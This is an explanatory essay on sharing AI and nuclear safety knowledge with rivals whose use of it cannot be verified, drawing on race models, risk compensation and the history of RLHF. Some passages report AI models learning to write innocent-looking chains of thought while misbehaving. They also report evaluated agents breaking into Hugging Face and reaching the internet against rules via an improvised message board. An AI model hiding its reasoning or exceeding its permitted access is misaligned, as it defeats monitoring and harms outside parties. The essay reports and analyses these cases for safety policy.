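# Sharing safety knowledge with less capable parties when its use cannot be verified

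## What is shared, with whom, and what neither side can check

The side ahead in a dangerous technology usually learns about its dangers first. American weapon designers worked out how to lock a nuclear warhead against unauthorised use, and AI developers find out, often by accident, which training methods produce models that misbehave. Such *safety-relevant knowledge* lowers the chance or harm of an accident or misuse. Since the early Cold War, governments have had to decide whether the *leader*, who holds the knowledge, should pass it to a less capable *recipient*. The decision is fairly easy between friends who open their laboratories to each other, but much harder when neither side can inspect the other, as is normal between rival states and competing companies.

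Many current AI models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. If training rewards a model for innocent-looking reasoning, the model may learn to write innocent reasoning and misbehave anyway. Suppose a developer has seen this happen in its own training and suspects that a weaker rival trains its models the same way. A short message would spare the rival the mistake. It would also save the rival some weeks of work and reveal a little about the developer's methods, and the developer might never learn how the rival used the information.

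OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it had accidentally let the chain of thought affect the reward in some training runs. It found no clear damage, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes the same kind of mistake at Anthropic, in around 8% of the training episodes of Claude Mythos Preview. If two of the best-resourced developers made this mistake, a smaller one plausibly will too.

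### Why help a rival at all

The selfish reason for a leader to share safety knowledge with a rival is *shared risk*, since an accident in the rival's laboratory can hurt the leader too. OpenAI reported that in July 2026, AI agents it was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts other people's AI models. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives examples from older technologies: pathogens escaped several times from Soviet biological weapons laboratories, criminals stole and used cyberweapons developed by the American government, and early-warning systems on both sides of the Cold War falsely reported nuclear attacks.

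*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) presents a simple model of two states doing research on AI. In every period, a state that does research has some probability φ of causing a failure, and each failure lowers both states' payoffs by λ. The weaker state's research therefore lowers the leader's payoff by φλ per period on average, however careful the leader is in its own laboratories. In one worked example, φλ is 0.25 and a period of research costs 1, so help that stopped the weaker state's failures altogether would be worth a quarter of a research budget to the leader in every period. Whatever the weaker state gains in the competition must be subtracted from that benefit, and most of the disagreement is about how much to subtract.

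*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows how much a leading country's safety can depend on a follower. It simulates a leading and a following country that both pause AI development for 24 months and keep doing safety research. The probability of catastrophe is 7% if the first country to finish after the pause ends the danger for everyone, and 79% if the follower's programme continues to completion regardless. The inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates, but the difference between the two figures comes almost entirely from what the follower does after the leader finishes.

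The leader may also lose its lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that collaboration raises the chance that whoever first deploys a superintelligent system knows how to align it, that is, how to make it pursue what its developers intend. A leader that is unsure of winning therefore has reason to want any rival that might win to be well informed about alignment.

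The benefit and the risk of helping both depend on the *capability gap*, meaning how far the recipient is behind. Only a party that can build the dangerous system can have an accident with it, and a party that close behind could also use the help to take the lead. Some recipients don't compete. They may be allies, public testing institutes or small companies that build on other people's models. A recipient that is behind and competing is a *laggard*.

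The gap is not a single quantity. Stafford and Trager count it in discoveries. Gan separates the distance in capability from the calendar lag (how long ago the leader was where the follower is now), and both of these from the catch-up time, which is how long the leader could stand still before the follower drew level. Suppose the follower's own research closes a fixed amount *a* of the gap each month, while knowledge that spreads from the leader closes a fixed fraction δ of whatever gap *G* remains. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after

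ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months.

Knowledge spreads strongly from leader to follower when the gap between them is wide and more weakly as it closes, so catching up takes longer than the lag suggests. If this spread initially supplies about four-fifths of the follower's progress, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up. Gan inferred the four-fifths from the six and twelve months, which came from a published scenario, so nobody has measured that share. If it is even roughly right, much of the leader's knowledge reaches the follower without anyone deciding to share it, and deliberately sharing safety knowledge adds to what the follower already receives.

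### From a warning to a working system

The leader can share safety knowledge in quite different forms, and the form affects how much the leader gives away and how much the recipient can check.

A **warning** is the smallest of them. The sender reports that something went wrong and advises the recipient not to do it. The message about chains of thought is a warning. A nuclear equivalent would be a notice that a certain type of early-warning radar raises false alarms. A warning contains no recipe, and the recipient can sometimes test it by reproducing the fault on a small scale.

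Sharing a **general concept** goes a step further, because the recipient learns what sort of solution exists. The permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that prevents the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, began as an idea simple enough to explain. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) write in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the United States could share basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s without compromising sensitive weapons information. A similar concept in AI is the principle that a model's reward should not depend on the text that monitors read. The principle can be stated in one sentence, but the recipient still has to do the engineering.

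**Written methods** include the safety standards that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes for reactor operators, and the safety frameworks in which AI developers set out how they will test a model for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find any. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes risk-management protocols and incident reporting as safer topics for talks with China than technical matters, because discussing them is less likely to advance Chinese AI.

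A party can also share **code or a device** that works on arrival. In the nuclear case, this is the finished lock rather than a description of it. For AI, Bucknall and colleagues point to two software platforms for testing models: Inspect, built by the British AI Safety Institute, and Moonshot, built by Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. An international network of AI safety institutes used both in a pilot exercise. A recipient of code avoids the work of building it but has to decide whether to trust whoever did.

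Some know-how, called *tacit knowledge*, cannot be conveyed in writing. It passes through **hands-on help**, with people from both sides working side by side. The American and British AI safety institutes have tested models together in this way, but they are allies. Nuclear cooperation between the United States and China crossed a wider divide. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes scientific exchange in which the United States was pre-eminent in nuclear science, nuclear power, and civil nuclear safety and security, while China was a latecomer in all of them and eager to learn. Hands-on help is the richest form of teaching, but it also lets visitors see the laboratory.

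Finally, the leader can offer the **use of a system without its design**. For example, it might use its best model to look for security holes in the recipient's software while keeping the model on its own computers. NATO had a similar arrangement for American warheads stationed in Europe. Allied crews trained to deliver the weapons, but the United States kept control of their locks and inner workings. In the AI case, the leader keeps a record of what the recipient does and can switch the service off, but the recipient has to show the leader its software.

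### What stays hidden

After sharing safety knowledge, the leader may be unable to tell whether the recipient uses it as intended. The recipient might leave a lock unused in a warehouse, and a tool that finds weaknesses in a model can also help someone exploit them. Bucknall and colleagues list the misuse of shared resources among the risks of cooperating on AI safety.

The recipient must worry whether what it received is true, complete and free of hidden flaws. Bucknall and colleagues also raise the possibility that one partner could plant a backdoor, a hidden means of access, in software both will use. A leading developer could omit a crucial detail without being dishonest. In its account of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI reports that in late May one of its teams noticed an agent posting to an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. The leaders who handled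 the incident in July did not know the board existed. If OpenAI had briefed a rival in June, it could have left this out without knowing it. Outside readers can catch some of these problems. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research recounts that OpenAI staff sent it an early draft and changed the text to address its most important criticisms.

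The recipient, in turn, cannot see what the leader is doing with the discoveries it keeps. It might accept a steady supply of safety advice and feel well treated while the leader secretly builds something that ends the competition.

Inspection is the obvious way to check all of this, but it can expose secrets. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) draws on work by the arms control scholars Vaynman and Volpe, who ask how easily an inspector can tell a technology's military use from its civilian one, and how deeply the technology is integrated into a country's military and economy. Inspectors need to see more when the two uses look alike, and if the technology is widely used, they see secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. AI looks hard to inspect on both counts, since the same data centre can serve customers in the morning and train a military system at night. Bucknall and colleagues add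 that inspectors in a data centre could learn about the hardware and its vulnerabilities.

*Verification* means checking by inspection or test that a party does what it says. Without inspectors, the two sides still have *partial visibility*, which is what each can infer from things that show anyway, such as products on sale, large purchases of chips, a wave of hiring or an accident too big to hide. Stafford and Trager argue that a laggard could hardly cheat on a large scale without hiring and spending that others would notice, and that a leader who hides a discovery usually has to forgo the profit of selling it. Both arguments seem sound for large programmes that need many people or want customers. They are weaker for a small team with a good idea, or for a leader who can use a discovery internally and sell nothing. Accidents are the worst source of information, because they reveal a problem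 only when the damage has been done.

### Gift, exchange and bargain

How much it matters that some things can't be checked depends on what the leader expects in return. In an *unconditional gift*, the leader expects nothing and shares because it wants the recipient to be safer. The leader still cares how the recipient uses the gift, and the recipient still has to believe the leader, but neither side has made a promise it could break.

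In a *trust-based exchange*, each side gives something in the expectation that the other will too, with no agreed penalty if it does not. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends such exchanges between the United States and China, covering the locations of major data centres and updates on the capabilities of AI systems inside the laboratories. The exchanges are meant to prepare the way diplomatically for later verification. Their weakness is that a government can send stale or selective information and collect fresh information in return.

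A *conditional bargain* makes sharing depend on the recipient doing or not doing something, and the sharing stops if the recipient breaks the terms. The best-known example is in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which offers civilian nuclear assistance to states that promise not to build nuclear weapons. Stafford and Trager propose an AI version in which the laggard stays out of the race for the most powerful systems. The leader then has to check for a forbidden programme as well as for misuse of the safety advice, because a recipient could use all the advice as intended and still run such a programme elsewhere.

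### What an equilibrium is

No court enforces a bargain between rival great powers, so it lasts only if keeping it suits both of them. Game theorists describe this using the idea of an *equilibrium*, which is a set of plans, one for each party, where no party could do better by changing only its own plan, though the outcome can be bad for all of them.

In Gan's illustrative example, two countries each choose whether to pause AI development or press on. If both pause, each gets 2.5. If both press on, each gets 1.0. If only one presses on, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Each country does better by pressing on whatever the other does, because it gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the other pauses and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the other presses on. So both press on and get 1.0 each, when both could have had 2.5 by pausing.

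Now suppose both countries have agreed to pause, and each would notice the other's secret advance in time with probability *p*. It would then resume its own programme, returning both to a payoff of 1.0. Cheating gives an average payoff of 1.0 × *p* + 3.2 × (1 − *p*), while keeping the agreement gives 2.5. The two are equal when *p* is about 0.32, so a one-in-three chance of timely discovery is enough to make mutual restraint an equilibrium, ignoring the resources needed for monitoring. About two in three attempts to cheat would still succeed at that point, which is little protection if a single success is a disaster. Racing also remains an equilibrium, since a country that expects the other to race still does best by racing.

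Delayed information can also be enough to sustain cooperation. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms that see each other's actions only after a delay. Each plans to keep to a slower pace until it sees the other speed up. This is an equilibrium at any delay if racing is dangerous enough, and at no delay if the danger is too mild. For dangers in between, it is an equilibrium only up to some maximum delay. Joint racing is also an equilibrium in all three cases.

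## Giving safety knowledge and asking for nothing back

Suppose a leader considers giving a rival some safety knowledge and asking for nothing in return. The leader would lose 2 units by preparing the gift and giving up a little of its lead, and it would lose 100 units if a disaster happened in the rival's laboratory. The chance of that disaster is 10% without the gift and 6% if the rival uses the gift properly. These invented numbers illustrate what the decision depends on.

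Proper use saves the leader 4 on average, which is four percentage points of 100. If *u* is the probability of proper use, the gift is worth 4*u* − 2 to the leader, so it is worth giving if *u* is above one half. The leader doesn't need to inspect anyone to decide this, as long as it can judge whether proper use is more likely than not. If a warning did the same good but sending it took only 0.2 from the leader, it would be worth sending if the chance of proper use were above 5%.

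The recipient might use the knowledge exactly as intended, feel safer, and start running experiments that it used to avoid. If the chance of disaster then falls only to 9%, the leader gains 1 from the lower risk but gives up 2 by sharing, so sharing is a net loss even when proper use is certain. With certain use, the leader breaks even at an 8% chance of disaster, which means it loses if the new experiments undo more than half of the improvement. If they pushed the chance above 10%, the leader would do better if the recipient never used the knowledge.

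This is *risk compensation*, which means taking more risk because a safety measure has made each risky act less dangerous. In moral hazard, by contrast, people take more risk because someone else bears the harm. Inspection does little to help against risk compensation, because an inspector would find the shared knowledge in use and every promise kept. Some people feared that PALs, by making warheads safer, would encourage riskier nuclear postures.

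### A race in which both sides can wait

Stafford and colleagues offer the most detailed treatment of the problem in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper marked preliminary. In their model, two states compete to deploy a technology that gives the first to succeed a decisive advantage. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and each can see the other's level. In every period, each state either waits or deploys a version of the technology no more powerful than its knowledge allows. At the end of the period, each has a fixed chance of moving up a level.

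A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster with it. Below that level, an attempt can win the race, cause a disaster that hits both states, or fizzle, in which case the race goes on. Waiting is attractive because mastery is safe, but the other state may win or cause a disaster in the meantime.

The choice of version creates a *safety-performance tradeoff*. A state at level 2 can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker one that it understands better. In one of the paper's examples, the powerful version fizzles 5% of the time, while the weaker one fizzles 50% of the time and causes a disaster 5% of the time. The powerful version's disaster risk, called the full implementation risk, varies in the example. If it is 20%, an unopposed attempt wins 75% of the time with the powerful version and 45% with the weaker one. A state at level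 1 has no safer version, so any attempt it makes carries the full implementation risk.

The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and a disaster gives both −1. The *enmity* between the two states, *e*, measures how much each minds losing to the other. It would be low between the United States and Britain and high between the United States and Russia. Since *e* is always below 1, even bitter enemies would rather lose than suffer the disaster.

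### Why a safer technology can do more harm

A simplified version of the model, using the same numbers, shows how safety can backfire. Give a state at level 2 a single attempt, and let it lose the race if the attempt fizzles. Write δ for the full implementation risk. The powerful version then has an expected payoff of −δ − 0.05*e* and the weaker version −0.05 − 0.5*e*. The state prefers the powerful version if

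δ < 0.05 + 0.45*e*.

With an enmity of 0.3, the threshold is 18.5%. Suppose the full risk starts at 25%. This is above the threshold, so the state deploys the weaker version, and the actual chance of disaster is 5%. Safety researchers then lower the full risk to 15%. The state switches to the powerful version, and the actual chance of disaster triples to 15%, although neither version has become more dangerous.

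After the switch, the state has no riskier option left, so if researchers cut the full risk again, from 15% to 10%, the actual risk falls with it. Safety improvements therefore always lower total risk beyond some point. In this example, though, the full risk would have to fall below 5% before the world was safer than at the start.

With an enmity of 0.6, the threshold is 32%, so the state already deploys the powerful version when the full risk is 25%, and cutting that risk to 15% is a straightforward gain. When enmity is higher, improvements become reliably useful at a lower level of safety, because a state desperate to win already takes risks that a calmer state would take only if the technology were safer.

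The pattern holds when both states react to each other over many periods. Stafford and colleagues start a race with the leader at level 2, the laggard at level 1 and an enmity of 0.3. If the full risk is above about 20%, there is an equilibrium in which neither state deploys anything while one is ahead, and both stick to the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still waits, but the two states would deploy their most powerful versions in a tie. Below about 17%, both states always deploy the most powerful version they have. Lowering the full risk from 21% to 16% therefore moves the race from its most cautious equilibrium to its most reckless one.

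Part of this change comes from the leader's expectations. When the full risk is high, the leader is willing to wait because it expects a laggard that catches up to behave cautiously. A safety improvement that makes the laggard's future behaviour more reckless removes that reason to wait. Where several equilibria exist, the paper reports the safest one, so real rivals could end up in a less safe one. The paper finds the same pattern when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, when no level of knowledge is perfectly safe, and when there are more than two racers.

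Modeling Cooperation, a research group that built an interactive tool for a related model, thinks a rise in total risk is highly unlikely in practice. In that model, risk compensation can cancel the benefit of a safety breakthrough, but total risk rises only if the breakthrough works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. Robert Trager worked on both this model and the one in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, so the difference hardly reflects opposing schools. Some of it probably arises because *Safety Not Guaranteed* lets states choose only between a few versions, so they change their behaviour in jumps. A state that could raise performance gradually might also lose the safety gain gradually.

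Newer work gives some support to the more worrying view. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share the danger of a disaster. The firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. If fear of disaster holds rivals back, giving them safety knowledge that reduces the danger also weakens their restraint.

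Stafford and colleagues advise researchers to consider when to share safety improvements. Armies have so far held back from fully autonomous weapons for fear of horrific mistakes, and a partial improvement might persuade governments to field them while serious risks remain. It may be better to withhold such results until they cut the risk substantially, or to make a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead. When states are bitter enemies, they may already be deploying their most powerful weapons, in which case sharing even small improvements helps. This is awkward for a leader, because small safety gains are then most reliably useful when shared with a bitter enemy, which the leader least wants to help and is least able to inspect.

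All of this concerns knowledge that makes a feared step safer. A warning about a danger the recipient had not suspected should instead make it more cautious. In the simplified model with an enmity of 0.3, if the full risk is 25% but the recipient thinks it is 15%, it deploys the powerful version. If it believes a warning about the true figure, it switches to the weaker version, and the actual chance of disaster falls from 25% to 5%. The message about training on chains of thought also makes a method look more dangerous than the recipient thought, so it creates no new feeling of safety that would lead the recipient to take more risk.

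### When the laggard catches up

A large gift may move the recipient up a whole knowledge level rather than just make one step safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a higher level lets a state build a more powerful version and deploy the old version more safely, so the gift also gives the recipient some capability. Whether this makes the race safer depends on what the recipient would have done if it had stayed behind.

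If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology has little chance of working, the laggard waits. Catching up then raises the total risk, because it gives the laggard something worth deploying. But a laggard that hates to lose and has a decent chance of winning with its current technology gambles on it, despite barely understanding it. If that laggard catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so the total risk falls.

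Let *w* be the chance that an attempt with level-1 technology ends the race, whether in victory or disaster. If two tied states both wait, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth −*e*/2. An attempt with the weaker version avoids that expected loss with probability *w* but adds a disaster risk of δ₁. The attempt is therefore worth making if *we* > 2δ₁, and neither state takes any risk if *we* < 2δ₁.

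A laggard that is sure to lose if it waits faces the whole loss of *e*, but its attempt carries the full risk δ₀, so it gambles, roughly, if *we* is more than δ₀. In one of the paper's examples, δ₁ is 1% and δ₀ is 11%. Catching up therefore makes the race more dangerous when *we* is between 0.02 and about 0.11, and safer when it is higher. The upper figure is approximate. The paper proves only that such a threshold exists if the weaker version is safe enough, the full risk is intermediate, and technical progress is either slow enough or fast enough.

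This makes half-measures look bad. A hostile laggard that is too far behind to gamble does little harm, but moderate help could make it just capable enough to try. One that is already gambling may need a lot of help before it becomes careful. The model can't be used to work out how much help would be enough, since it has only three levels of knowledge and compares a gap with an exact tie. Stafford and colleagues warn against using it to argue in general for closing or widening gaps. Reducing enmity may be better, because in their model it never makes a disaster more likely.

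There is some evidence that people who fall behind become reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose it, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Experimental participants aren't governments, and the result is about being behind rather than receiving safer technology. Still, it fits the model's frustrated laggard better than the idea that those who fall behind give up.

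### Whom to help in other models

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask which AI developer an outside body, such as a government, should subsidise. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between safety and performance. Its chance of winning is its share of the total performance of all developers. The key parameter, θ, sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If θ is 1, a developer that doubles its performance without spending more on safety halves its odds of avoiding a disaster.

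When θ is fairly high, subsidising the more productive developer is safer than subsidising the weaker one. A bigger lead reduces the competitive pressure on the leader, so it can spend more on safety, while a smaller lead encourages both developers to neglect safety. When θ is very high, giving no subsidy is safer still. When θ is low and every developer can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise the weaker developer, because safety is then cheap enough for evenly matched rivals to keep investing in it.

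If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the stronger developer is better than helping the weaker one whenever θ is above −1, that is, unless better performance makes systems much safer. A large enough subsidy to any single developer can also make disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because the others become almost unable to compete. This second result fails if developers value performance for its own sake as well as winning.

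Jensen and colleagues find that when one developer thinks a disaster would be much worse than the other does, subsidising the less worried developer is often safer than subsidising the more careful one. The careful developer won't compromise much on safety even under pressure, but the other will, so relieving the pressure on the other does more good. Helping the careful developer is reliably better in one case, when only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is nearly free. Jensen and colleagues checked these results numerically at many combinations of parameters but did not prove them.

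The subsidy model and *Safety Not Guaranteed* reach different conclusions about bitter rivals because they assume help has different effects. In the subsidy model, a laggard can put extra computing power straight into performance, and every gain in performance raises its chance of winning, so helping it draw level intensifies the contest. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that catches up gains a safer route to the same performance, and its chance of completing the technology doesn't depend on how far ahead the other state is. The subsidy model covers cheaper computing, whereas pure safety knowledge would increase what each unit of safety spending achieves. The subsidy model's advice to favour the leader therefore applies best to gifts that add a lot of capability.

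Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also find close races dangerous, but for a different reason. In their model, each state starts with a certain capability and gives up a unit of performance for every unit of safety. A parameter called *decisiveness* sets how reliably the better performer wins. If the better performer always wins and both states know each other's capability, the leader's chance of deploying safely is the gap in capability divided by the enmity, capped at 1. With an enmity of 0.9, narrowing the gap from 0.6 to 0.3 raises the chance of disaster from 33% to 67%.

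So halving the gap doubles the risk, at a level of enmity where a tie can be safer in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. The results differ because the models give states different options. In this model, states decide once and can't wait for better knowledge, and a laggard that catches up doesn't gain a safer way to reach the same performance. The only way to win a close race is therefore to cut safety. The danger shrinks as decisiveness falls, because cutting safety gains little when luck decides much of the outcome.

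The same model is a reminder that sharing safety knowledge can reveal how far ahead the giver is. In 1957, the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme, and the US Air Force estimated that hundreds of Soviet missiles might exist by 1959. The United States built missiles quickly to close a gap that did not exist. By 1961, it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented this race. A detailed safety briefing could similarly discourage a recipient from racing by showing that it has little chance of winning. But if the briefing showed that the two were close, and the race was highly decisive, the recipient would have a new reason to hurry.

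### When losers can cause the disaster

In the basic version of this last model, only the winner deploys the technology. An extension also counts the loser's safety, with a weight of up to one half. Giving the loser more weight makes disaster more likely, whatever the states know about each other, for two reasons. First, the loser's choices now matter, and the loser is usually the less capable state, which tends to invest less in safety. Second, each state keeps a smaller share of the benefit of its own caution, as a country does when it cuts carbon emissions, so it invests less. If neither state knows its own capability and enmity is 0.9, giving the loser equal weight lowers the safety that both choose by up to 45%.

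In a summary of an earlier version of the paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager suggested that if losers can cause the disaster, policymakers should shift their attention from low-capability to high-capability actors, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader. They reasoned that weak states become more careful when their choices matter even if they lose, while strong states take less care. In the published article's conclusion, they instead point to agreements that share technology or make transfers to keep weak laggards out of the race.

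The advice to help the leader is meant for an outside party, so a leader deciding whether to help its rival can't follow it directly. But the leader's decision still depends heavily on whether losers can cause disasters. In the earlier example, the giver gives up 2 to save 4. If only the winner can cause a disaster, and the recipient has a 20% chance of winning, the expected saving falls to 0.8 and the gift is no longer worth making. If the recipient can cause the disaster whether it wins or loses, the saving is still 4.

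Which case applies to AI depends on whether progress is sudden or gradual. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier draft of the same work, suggests that a sudden discovery by one developer would put most of the risk on the winner. With gradual progress, the laggards would have powerful systems of their own by the time the race ended. Recent experience looks more like the gradual case. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation, so a developer's systems can evidently harm others before the developer has won the race.

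### What happened with cars

The best-known measurements of risk compensation come from road safety. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman studied the safety equipment that American law began requiring in new cars in the 1960s. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20% higher without it. Peltzman concluded that drivers had offset nearly all of this benefit, partly by driving more dangerously. Some of his data suggested that fewer car occupants but more pedestrians died. A leader that gives safety knowledge to a rival is in something like the pedestrians' position, because the rival may take risks that endanger the leader and that the leader cannot control.

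Later research has been more favorable to safety equipment. In a 2003 study of seat-belt use across the United States, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that greater use reduced traffic deaths overall, though by less than the federal road-safety agency had assumed. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly. Modeling Cooperation likewise treats seat belts and bicycle helmets as cases where risk compensation reduces the benefit without eliminating it.

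The evidence from cars looks more like a lower bound on risk compensation than a forecast for emerging technologies. Most drivers aren't racing each other, but Modeling Cooperation expects compensation to be worse in emerging technologies because companies will use any room for extra risk to outcompete their rivals. If compensation were only as strong as it is on the roads, many gifts of safety knowledge would still be worthwhile, including the one at the start of this section, as long as the recipient offset less than half of the improvement by taking more risk. But a leader has no comparable data on a rival's laboratory.

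The leader can often see whether the recipient already releases the most powerful systems it can build, which is almost as useful to know. A recipient that does so has little room to take more risk, so better safety knowledge should make its systems safer. A recipient that is visibly holding back a system for fear of an accident is the most likely to release that system in response to a small safety improvement.

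## Safety knowledge that also makes the recipient more capable

In the earlier example, the leader lost 2 units by sharing, partly because its lead shrank. How much the lead shrinks depends on *capability leakage*, the gain in the recipient's performance that comes with the safety knowledge. A coded lock causes very little leakage because it doesn't make the warhead more powerful. Many AI safety methods cause more, because a model that does what its users want is both safer and easier to sell.

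### A safety method that became a product

The best-known case is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people judge examples of a model's behaviour and the model learns from their judgements to behave in ways they prefer. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for simulated robots and Atari games. RLHF is useful because people can often recognise good behaviour even when they can't write down a rule that defines it, and a system that learns from a faulty rule may follow the rule and do something nobody wanted. Collecting the judgements was cheap. In one case, 5,000 judgements took about five hours, which would have cost about $36 at the American minimum wage.

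OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on web pages, not to follow instructions helpfully and safely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained it to do so in three steps. First, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a second model learned to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, the main model answered another 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it so that its answers scored higher with the second model. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT.

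The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. They preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. InstructGPT was also safer in some ways. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when prompted to be respectful, but it was no less biased.

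The small model had not become smarter than GPT-3. The contractors were judging answers to the kinds of prompts that OpenAI's customers sent. On some academic tests of reading and translation, the training made models slightly worse. Researchers call such a loss an *alignment tax*, and Ouyang and colleagues removed most of it by mixing some of the original training data back in. OpenAI explained in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that RLHF "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since RLHF used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training.

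Knowledge of RLHF would still be valuable to a rival. A lagging developer that had already paid to train a large model could use RLHF to turn it into a product customers wanted, at little extra cost. One that could afford only a small model could offer answers that people preferred to those of a much larger untuned model. RLHF also made models easier to misuse, because a model that is better at following instructions is also better at following harmful ones. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT was more toxic than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

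OpenAI published the method and made InstructGPT the default model for its customers in January 2022. In November it released ChatGPT, which it had trained in a similar way. Other researchers soon simplified the method. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes three successors that learn from people's preferences without necessarily training a separate model to predict them. One of them, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, doesn't need people to compare answers, only to judge whether each one is desirable. A safety method that also makes models more capable can therefore become easier to copy after its release.

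People who worry about AI risk still disagree about how much harm RLHF research did. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a researcher's defense of his work on the method, guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. He credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. Another commenter argued that the team behind ChatGPT would have built RLHF or something equally good anyway. Neither claim rests on much data, but the second matters to any leader, because sharing a method adds to the recipient's capabilities only what it would not have found itself.

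If the recipient would have found the method anyway, sharing it also brings less benefit. Suppose that of the 2 units the leader lost in the earlier example, 0.5 was the work of preparing the gift and 1.5 was lost lead. When the recipient was certain to use the gift properly, it saved 4, for a net gain of 2. Now suppose the recipient would have found the whole method alone after a quarter of the race, and that losses and savings build up evenly over time. The lost lead shrinks to about 0.4 and the saving to 1, but preparing the gift still takes 0.5, so the leader gains only about 0.1. "They would have found it anyway" is therefore a weak reason to share. It becomes a good reason if the recipient would have found only the profitable part, because sharing then adds safety and does little to make the recipient more capable.

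### How experts rate the risks

Bucknall and colleagues also use RLHF as their example of a safety technique that improves performance. They separate four risks that a country takes when it works with a rival on AI safety:

- The work may advance the frontier, so that the best systems anywhere become more capable.
- It may advance the rival in particular, which narrows the gap.
- It may expose sensitive information about something other than AI. To estimate the danger from AI hacking, for example, researchers may need to know the details of a country's digital infrastructure.
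- It may open a way to do harm, for example if the rival misuses a shared resource.

When safety knowledge also improves capabilities, the risk to a leader of sharing it depends on who gains. If both sides gain equally, the leader keeps its lead, but everyone reaches dangerous systems sooner. If only the rival gains, the leader's lead shrinks, and it has less time to be careful.

Bucknall and colleagues rate four areas of research against these risks, on a scale where the highest rating they give is "moderate":

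| Area | Advancing the frontier | Advancing the rival | Exposing sensitive information | Opening a way to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

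*Protocols* are agreed procedures, such as safety frameworks and common rules for reporting incidents. They are the best suited to sharing because writing them mostly means organising existing knowledge. The two sides can keep to subjects they both understand, avoid anything secret, and work without access to each other's AI systems. The remaining danger is political, since governments and companies sometimes use standard-setting to favour themselves. Bucknall and colleagues mention Chinese influence over telecommunications standards but regard such misuse as the exception.

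*Verification mechanisms* confirm claims about an AI system or the computers used to train or run it. A tool that confirms how much computing power a company used to train a model doesn't make the model better. The parties can also agree beforehand on what a tool may reveal. The Open Skies Treaty did this for surveillance flights by allowing only certified sensors with a fixed resolution. Some tools carry more risk. A mathematical proof of how a system behaves could reveal properties its developers hadn't noticed, and building checks into chips may require detailed knowledge of the chips. A partner might also hide a flaw in a tool that would let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

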